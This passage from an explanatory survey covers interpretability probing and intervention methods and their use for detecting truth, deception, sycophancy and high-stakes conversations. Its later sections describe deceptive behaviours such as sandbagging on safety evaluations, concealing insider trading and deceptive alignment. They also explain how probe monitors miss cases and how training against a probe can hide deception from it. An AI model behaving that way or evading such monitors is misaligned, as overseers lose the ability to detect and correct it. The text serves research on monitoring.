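Erasure can produce vectors that no real input would produce. Researchers can instead copy activations from one input to another, a method often called activation patching. They run the network on a donor input and save its activations at a chosen layer and position. They run it again on a second input, replacing the activations at the same place with the donor's. If the output changes to the one expected for the donor input, the later layers use something that differs between the two sets of activations. Patching copies every difference between those sets, so the two inputs should be alike except in the property of interest.

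Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, used probes and swaps to study models that take images as well as text. The models were shown a grid of cards, each with a cost, a weight, a colour, a type and a list of compatible cards. From a grid of eight, they had to choose the one set of three that fitted the budgets and the other rules. Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly from single cards but found the valid set in only 19.75% of cases. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered every question about the facts correctly for 362 of 400 full grids, but chose the valid set in only 5.8% of those 362. Random guessing would succeed in 1 of 56 cases, or 1.8%.

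Linear probes on the activations just before the answer partly predicted which cards belonged to the solution. Across four models, the probes scored cases where a card was in the solution above cases where it was not with an average probability of 0.69 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The models therefore held some information about the parts of the solution, but this is far from holding the whole solution. Separate guesses about single cards also may not combine into a set that satisfies the rules.

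Dai and colleagues altered the grid to make one of the wrong cards look attractive, with a low cost and the right colour, without changing the valid choice. They kept the cases where a model solved the original grid but failed on the altered one, then copied activations from the original run into the altered run at every prompt position. With four cards, this swap at the first layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B corrected 96% of the failures. Activations from an unrelated grid corrected none.

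This first number means little by itself, since replacing everything at the first layer is almost the same as showing the model the original grid. The drop between later layers is more informative. The swap still corrected 88% of failures at layer 24 but only 3% at layer 27, which suggests that the model had by then moved the relevant information to the positions where it writes its answer. Swapping only the image positions worked best in early layers, while swapping only the text positions began to help later. The swaps indicate where the decision still depends on the prompt's activations. They do not show that a complete solution was already present there, and they apply only to cases in which a tempting card had misled the model.

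### Removing weights instead of activations

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for the part of a network that computes a variable, rather than for a trace of it in the activations. Their method freezes the network's weights and learns which neurons within a layer to switch off. It rewards selections whose remaining neurons give similar outputs for inputs that share a value of the variable and different outputs for inputs that don't, and it penalizes keeping many neurons. The neurons that remain are the candidate circuit.

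The researchers first test whether a simple classifier, given the circuit's output for only one example of each value, can recognize the value for new inputs. They then switch off the circuit in the full network to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

A small network that computed the remainder of $a^2 + b$ after division by 113 shows why circuit probing can be better than an ordinary probe. The computation requires $a^2$ but not $b^2$. A linear probe still recovered $b^2$ with 100% accuracy, because each value of $b$ has its own vector and the probe can learn which square goes with which vector. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, close to the 50% possible just by recognizing individual numbers, since the squares of $b$ and $113 - b$ leave the same remainder.

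Amnesic probing gave a misleading result in this case. Erasing $b^2$ with LEACE lowered the network's accuracy, as if the network used it. To remove every linear trace of $b^2$, LEACE had to damage the information about which number $b$ was, which the network does need. A drop in accuracy after erasure therefore shows that the network uses something tied to the erased variable, but that may be a different variable.

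Lepori and colleagues also used circuit probing to search GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, for neurons that compute whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In the small version, switching off a circuit in the sixth layer's attention made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", even in sentences more complicated than those they had used to find the circuit. Switching off the same number of random neurons outside the circuit did no harm. They found no such circuit in a larger version. They warn that their method can provide evidence that a network computes a variable, but not that it doesn't. Neurons also often serve several purposes, so switching them off may disturb more than one variable.

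### Right information, wrong answer

If networks can hold information they do not use, they should sometimes hold the right answer and give a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found signs of this in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They gave it 800 sums, such as 327 + 471, and probed the activations at the equals sign, just before it answered. The model got about half of the sums wrong. In the last layers, probes predicted the first digit of the correct answer with more than 90% accuracy. Even if all the probes' errors fell on sums the model got wrong, the probes were still right for roughly 80% or more of those sums.

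A probe could do this by reading the two numbers and adding them itself. Sun and colleagues tested that possibility at layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88–100% accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have predicted the sum there too, but they predicted it reliably only in much later layers. The researchers cautiously conclude that the model holds partial and noisy information about the result, which the probe refines. A probe trained on so many errors might also learn how this model typically goes wrong and correct for it.

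Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to use such a signal to improve answers. They trained a linear probe to detect whether a model's written solution to a mathematics problem would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe rated a random wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one with probability 0.95. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same for both, at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. On a smaller sample, the probe scored 0.79 after the first step of the reasoning and 0.80 after the full solution, while a classifier given only the text of the first step scored 0.59.

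The researchers then made four attempts to turn the signal into better answers:

- Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most 4 points. At the strongest setting, it cost the 3B model 6 points.
- Choosing the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 gave the 3B model 62% accuracy, while a majority vote gave 75%.
- Asking the models to revise all their solutions cost 3 points. Revising only the solutions that the researchers knew to be wrong gained 1 point.
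- Mixing activations from a correct solution half and half into a new attempt reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal indicates errors but does not cause them. The failure of the last attempt is weak evidence for this, because the correct solution consisted of different text and its activations may have disrupted the new attempt for reasons unrelated to the error signal. There is also evidence against their conclusion, since subtracting the error direction in the same experiment raised a 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages would fit a set of only 15 problems, in which case the gain is two more correct answers. The four attempts do show that an accurate probe direction does not automatically provide a way to control the model.

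Reading the signal can still be useful. Sun and colleagues applied their arithmetic probes to written solutions and asked the model to redo the steps the probes flagged. The model corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and introduced no errors into the correct ones.

A different intervention had a much larger effect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses activations from a model's written reasoning to build a separate direction for each question. Turning a single activation vector towards this direction before the model answered raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when the model wrote out its full reasoning. Using an average direction for each task brought no improvement. But the researchers built each question's direction from activations already sorted by whether they led to the correct answer,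 so the direction might simply carry that answer. The experiment shows that the later layers can use such information when someone supplies it, but not that the model could have found it unaided.

### Which part of a probe's direction matters

A probe's direction combines many smaller patterns, and the network may use only some of them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took such a direction apart. They studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. The tool they used is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features:

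$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i \qquad \text{and so} \qquad w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active it is for this input. The size of $w \cdot d_i$ measures how strongly the probe responds to the feature. The researchers also estimated how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's output toward "True" or "False".

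The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, although chance would give fewer than one. Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activations. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed it for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. The probe's output shifted most when the probe-only features were removed. The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case, so the interventions had not simply broken it.

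The shared features' larger effect is unsurprising, since the researchers had picked them partly for their estimated influence on the answer. The gap was also smaller, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones, when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The more useful finding is that a strong weight in the probe is weak evidence of a feature's effect on the model. The changes also did not make the model honest. In one test, they switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, whether or not the new answer was correct.

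### Can researchers trust the interventions?

All of this assumes that an intervention changes the target property and little else. A network that uses the property may seem to ignore it if the intervention leaves some of the property in place. The intervention may also damage other information, which can make a network seem to use a property it ignores.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems. They asked BERT to fill in the verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with the subject, "boy", and not with "keys". After changing the subject's number in BERT's activations, they checked the result with separate probes trained on different sentences. One probe read the number of the subject and the other read the number of the distracting noun.

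Completeness $C$ measures how close the first probe's output comes to the goal. If the goal is to turn singular into plural and the probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the goal is removal, the probe should give each number a probability of 0.5. An output of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.3 away from this, out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 0.4. Selectivity $S$ (here in a different sense from the one used for control tasks) measures how little the second probe's output changes. Reliability combines the two:

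$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

| Method, at its most reliable setting in the last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: move the vector to the other side of linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: change the vector until a nonlinear probe's output changes | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: repeated projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE: remove the directions that a linear predictor could use | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

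AlterRep and INLP used the same linear probes, so the large difference between their scores comes from how they use the probes' directions. AlterRep replaces the property, while INLP removes it. Canby and colleagues suspect that removal is a flawed goal. Every English subject is singular or plural, so a vector that encodes neither matches no real sentence, and the checking probes were never trained on one. Part of INLP's low score may therefore reflect how these probes respond to unfamiliar vectors.

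No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear edits did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. More reliable interventions tended to have a larger effect on BERT's choice of verbs, as one would expect if BERT uses the subject's number. The experiment covered only one small model and two properties, but *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B. It reports that a newer editing method achieved perfect completeness and, in nearly all tests, was more reliable than AlterRep and FGSM.

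These findings weaken some of the earlier evidence more than the rest. When removing information has no effect, as with phrase boundaries in BERT, the removal may have been incomplete. An edit that changes the output in a predicted direction, as in the Othello studies, is harder to dismiss, particularly if random edits of the same size do nothing.

Collateral damage depends partly on the technique. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that every projection shortens the vectors, so enough rounds would reduce them to zero. In a test on gender in word vectors, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference of means protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relations between words less. Davies and Khakzar point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that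 more powerful edits can be more complete but also cause more damage, which makes it hard to tell what changed the output.

A network may also have backup pathways, which let a later layer rebuild what a researcher has removed from an earlier one. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, then trained new probes on the layers after it. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 points, so BERT had largely restored it. When they removed it from a later layer, the probes lost 17 to 46 points. An unchanged output after an early removal is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a property. Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher has to probe the later layers and, if the property has come back, remove it there too.

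## Probing for distinctions that matter for safety

Researchers developed probes on properties such as tense and board positions, which are easy to label correctly. Language model developers care more about whether a model internally separates true statements from false ones, honest answers from deceptive ones, harmful requests from harmless ones, and safety tests from real use.

Good behaviour in a safety test, like a high task score, can come from different internal states. The test would not distinguish a model that always answers honestly from one that does so only when something in the input marks it as a test. Barez and colleagues warn that the usual safety measures work on behaviour and can miss failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to have the goals its developers intended. These measures include training on human feedback and red-teaming, in which testers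 try to provoke bad behaviour.

### Truth and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a probe on a language model's activations to estimate whether a statement the model reads or writes is true. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that the probe was a small network with three hidden layers and that Azaria and Mitchell trained versions of it on five layers of two models. They trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning facts about one topic. The probe was highly accurate, but detecting a false statement that a model only reads is not the same as detecting a lie by the model.

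Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that such probes fail in very basic ways. They used a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights (*Still no lie detector for LLMs*). Azaria and Mitchell's probe, trained only on affirmative statements, did not work on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned something that correlates with truth only in the training data. For example, it might detect that Beijing and China are closely associated, which would give the right answer for "Beijing is in China" and the wrong one for "Beijing is not in China".

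Marks and Tegmark tested this explanation by training probes on statements together with their opposites. In the larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, which close association can't explain. Control probes that had learned only to recognize probable text did worse than chance on some of the data where true statements tend to be improbable.

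### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, worked out why a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated ones. They approximated the activations for each statement by

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for statements of that topic and form, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both forms. The vector $t_P$ does the same for affirmative statements, but for negated ones it points the opposite way.

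For affirmative statements, the difference between the true and false averages is $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a difference-of-means probe learns the direction $t_G + t_P$. For negated statements, the difference is $2(t_G - t_P)$. How well the probe separates them depends on

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If the two vectors are equally long, this is zero and the probe can't separate true from false negated statements. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe gets them backwards. In layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that a probe trained only on affirmative statements did not accurately separate true from false negated ones, whereas $t_G$ separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC, the usual name for the ranking measure in several earlier experiments, is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

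They then built a lie detector that uses a statement's position along $t_G$ and along another direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. It was about 94% accurate both on simple factual statements about new topics and on replies that Llama-3-8B wrote in role-plays, such as an estate agent answering a buyer's question about insects when the house has termites.

| Method | New topics | Role-play replies |
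|---|---|---|
| Detector with $t_G$ and statement form | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels | 84.8% | 73% |

The new detector was no better than logistic regression on new topics, but it did much better on the role-plays. The role-play test was small, though. The model wrote 208 replies, and one of the researchers sorted them by hand into clear lies, clear truthful replies and others. Only the 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies were counted, so 94% accuracy means about six errors. The reported uncertainty of 1.5 points comes from varying the training sample. Having only 104 test replies adds more than two points of uncertainty.

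### Truth at other layers and in harder tasks

*Truth is Universal* examined a single layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four models and found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. In layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers $t_G$ explained more. The formula above predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements will label negated statements backwards in early layers and correctly in later ones. Poulis and colleagues observed this pattern. From layer 4 the probe was almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated ones was close to zero. They conclude that the pair of directions marks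 a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

Some of the tested statements take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." For these statements and for arithmetic, truth became readable in later layers than it did for single facts. Probes also transferred much less well when statements required a few steps. One counting task with only two cities gave results like those for single facts, probably because the model could check each city separately instead of counting.

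Prompting the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the truth directions considerably, and could improve transfer to other factual statements. Poulis and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Schouten and colleagues, in which adding a premise before a statement could change a truth probe's output. So a truth probe that scores high on simple statements about cities may fail at another layer, under another prompt or on a harder question.

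### From false statements to deception

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some of them reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. For example, an estate agent who knows a house has termites could tell a buyer that the last inspection found no insects. If that is literally true, a probe for false statements would not flag it.

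Another approach is to train a probe on deception directly. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research did this with a Llama model of 70 billion weights and tested their probes on unfamiliar cases, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly in safety evaluations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used similar training data with a model of 8 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B. They cut the last five words from each of 306 true facts and placed an instruction before each fact that the assistant was either honest or deceptive. The probe read only the activations on the fact, which was worded identically in both cases, so it could not detect the word "deceptive" in the text it read.

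Bajwa and Poesio tested these probes on two unfamiliar data sets, AI Liar and Roleplaying. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive answers were again identical, and only the situation described beforehand made an answer deceptive. In Roleplaying, the situation was the same but the answers differed. They also trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as a request for help with a failing dam, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim.

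| Property | Unfamiliar test data | Best AUROC on data like the training data | Best AUROC on unfamiliar data | Estimated detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | AI Liar (54 examples) | 1.000 | 0.992 | 86% |
| Deception | Roleplaying (742 examples) | 1.000 | 0.706 | 6% |
| High stakes | Real conversations (2,984 examples) | 0.996 | 0.774 | 10% |
| Sycophancy | Arithmetic (1,000 examples) | 0.976 | 0.879 | 25% |

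The last column is a rough calculation, because an AUROC does not fix a detection rate. If the probe's scores for both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of $A$ corresponds to a detection rate of

$$D = \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) - 2.33\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$, and 2.33 is the threshold that 1% of the harmless cases exceed. Real scores may have a different shape. AI Liar has only 27 honest examples, so a single false alarm would already be a rate of 3.7%.

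The two deception results may differ because the probe can succeed on the training data and AI Liar by detecting what kind of situation the prompt describes. This doesn't help on Roleplaying, where the situation is the same for both answers. The 70-billion-weight model did much better on Roleplaying, with an AUROC of 0.964, or about 59% detection under the same assumptions. Bajwa and Poesio consider size a plausible reason, but they did not test a larger model themselves.

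### Labels that follow the wording

The sycophancy probe shows how easily a label can follow something else. Every sycophantic reply agrees with the user. Most of the other replies contradict the user, but 29% agree because the user was right. A probe that detected only agreement would rank a sycophantic reply above all the contradicting ones and tie with the rest, which gives it an AUROC of

$$0.71 \times 1 + 0.29 \times 0.5 = 0.855$$

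The best probe scored 0.976 on data like its training data, so it must have used more than agreement there. It scored 0.879 on the arithmetic data. If about the same share of the non-sycophantic replies agree in that data, a probe that detected only agreement would score almost as well. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut, which would require comparing sycophantic replies only with honest agreements.

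A probe can also learn features specific to one topic. Bürger and colleagues removed both truth directions from a model's activations for statements about cities and could still train a probe to separate the true statements from the false ones. This probe failed on other topics, so it had learned features that correlate with truth only for cities.

A probe for test awareness runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a researcher uses benchmark questions as examples of tests and users' messages as examples of real use. The benchmark questions are probably tidier and more often multiple choice, so the probe can separate the groups by style. The researcher could instead use each question twice, changing only whether an introduction calls it a test or a real request. This removes the difference in style, but the probe may then detect traces of the introduction. To show that the model distinguishes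 tests from real use, the probe would also have to work on tests that have no such introduction and look like ordinary requests.

### Probes as cheap monitors

Probes are attractive as monitors because they read activations the model already computes. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe on one layer needs about 4,096 multiplications per token. Checking the conversation with a second model of the same size takes about 8 billion per token, roughly two million times as many.

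This agrees with Bajwa and Poesio's account of a 2025 study of high-stakes conversations, in which McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations that GPT-4o had written. The best probes combined information from every token, while probes that read only the last token consistently did poorly. A probe that learned how much weight to give each token performed about as well as language models trained as monitors while using up to a million times less computation.

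On real conversations, this probe had an AUROC of about 0.96 with a model of 70 billion weights. Bajwa and Poesio's version on their smaller model reached only 0.755, and they again suggest size as the reason. But when McKenzie and colleagues compared models of 8, 27 and 70 billion weights, they got scores of 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916. This suggests that size explains only a small part of the gap. The two probes also differed in other ways, since Bajwa and Poesio trained on a sample of 1,500 examples per class and left out formatting tokens.

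Even a good monitor raises many false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are deceptive, and a probe detects 59% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 59 deceptive conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Blocking all of these users would be a mistake, but a developer could send the flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate checker. The slower checker then has to process only about 1% of the traffic, but it doesn't receive the 41 deceptive conversations that the probe missed.

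### Finding the step where reasoning fails

A monitor would be more useful if it could also indicate where a long piece of reasoning went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on difficult mathematics problems with two Qwen3 models, of 4 and 8 billion weights. To obtain labels, they restarted the model from many points in each wrong solution and counted how often it still reached the correct answer. If $V_t$ is the chance of success after step $t$, the best chance still to come is

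$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \geq t} V_{t'}$$

The fatal step is the first one at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 0.6 at the start and then 0.5, 0, 0.4, 0 and 0 after the five steps. The second step isn't fatal, because the chance rises again at the third, but the fourth is, because the chance then stays at 0. In other wrong solutions, the chance is never above 0.1, even at the start, so the problem seems to be beyond the model. A near miss stays recoverable throughout but still ends in a wrong answer.

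The researchers first trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model went back to revise something. Before the experiment, they had decided to require an advantage of 0.05, which the probe did not reach. For the larger model, the probe assigned at least a 50% probability of being correct to 81% of the solutions with a fatal step and 47% of the near misses. A monitor using this threshold would therefore miss most solutions ruined by one step.

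A differently trained probe on the same layers reversed this order. In the larger model, the original probe scored a random solution with a fatal step above a random near miss 76% of the time, whereas the new probe did so 40% of the time. The order therefore depends on the probe's training, so researchers can't treat it as a fixed judgement by the model. Subhnil and colleagues had trained the new probe to predict the success rates of restarts, which are by definition higher at the end of a near miss. The probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal.

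The probes did worst at finding the fatal step itself. Fatal steps tend to come late, typically about 70% of the way through a solution for the smaller model, so a simple rule is to guess the same relative position every time. The researchers trained a probe on the locations of fatal steps and tested it on 2,289 new solutions from the smaller model, counting a guess as correct if it was within two steps. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five probes beat it in one of two training set-ups, so the probes may have picked up a little information beyond the solution's length.

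This doesn't show that the activations contain no better information. For about half of the solutions, the activations the researchers used for the last step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy, since they rest on 4 to 16 restarts at each point. Searching with restarts found the fatal step within two steps in 80.4% of cases, but this comparison favours the search because it used the same restarts that defined the labels.

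### A useful signal or a representation of truth

A probe used as a monitor only needs to stay reliable on the conversations it is used to check. Its operator may not care whether it detects deception or something that usually accompanies deception, as long as the two continue to occur together. The operator does need to know the probe's detection and false-alarm rates on realistic data, and has to measure them again when the model, the prompts or the users change.

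The claim that a model represents truth needs more support from controls for wording and probability, tests on new kinds of statements, and interventions. Marks and Tegmark provided some of each. In one experiment, they added a truth direction to Llama-2-13B's activations on false statements about Spanish words. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model calls the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. A difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. Subtracting that direction from the activations on true statements shifted the model towards calling them false, with a score of 0.97.

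The direction for merely probable text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same tests, although its probe classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be probable. An intervention can therefore work partly by changing something other than the labeled property. Marks and Tegmark also limit their claim to simple, uncontroversial facts, for which they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the probing methods they examined are unlikely to measure language models' beliefs, even if the models have them.

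Bajwa and Poesio found that the best direction for detecting a property may not be the best for changing it. Logistic regression detected deception and high stakes best on unfamiliar data, but the difference of means had more effect when added to the model's activations. On unfamiliar data, adding it mostly changed how the model judged a conversation it had read. Another language model rated the model's own replies as hardly more deceptive than before. A direction that changes a model's answers about deception therefore may not control whether the model deceives.

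### Training against a probe

If a probe detects deception, a developer may want to train the model until the probe stops detecting it. For a linear probe with weights $w$, this could mean adding the probe's score to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, w \cdot h$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the probe's score in the loss. The added term falls whenever training moves the activations $h$ in the direction opposite to $w$. The model might then deceive less, or it might deceive as often as before but with activations that the probe no longer responds to. The loss favours the first outcome only if $L_{\text{task}}$ also penalizes deception.

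The activations may not have to change much to evade the probe. In the earlier example of tense, removing one direction made the original probe fail, but a new probe could still detect tense. Choosing between trained models by their probe scores creates a milder version of the same risk, because it favours models in which the probe happens to miss deception.

A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some probes and test cases out of training and selection. After training, she can also fit a new probe to fresh examples. This requires reliable labels for the trained model's deceptive answers, which are harder to get if training has also made the deception less obvious to people. If the new probe finds nothing either, the deception may be gone or may have taken a form that this kind of probe can't detect. She would then have to test the model's behaviour for deception in situations that did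 not appear in its training.
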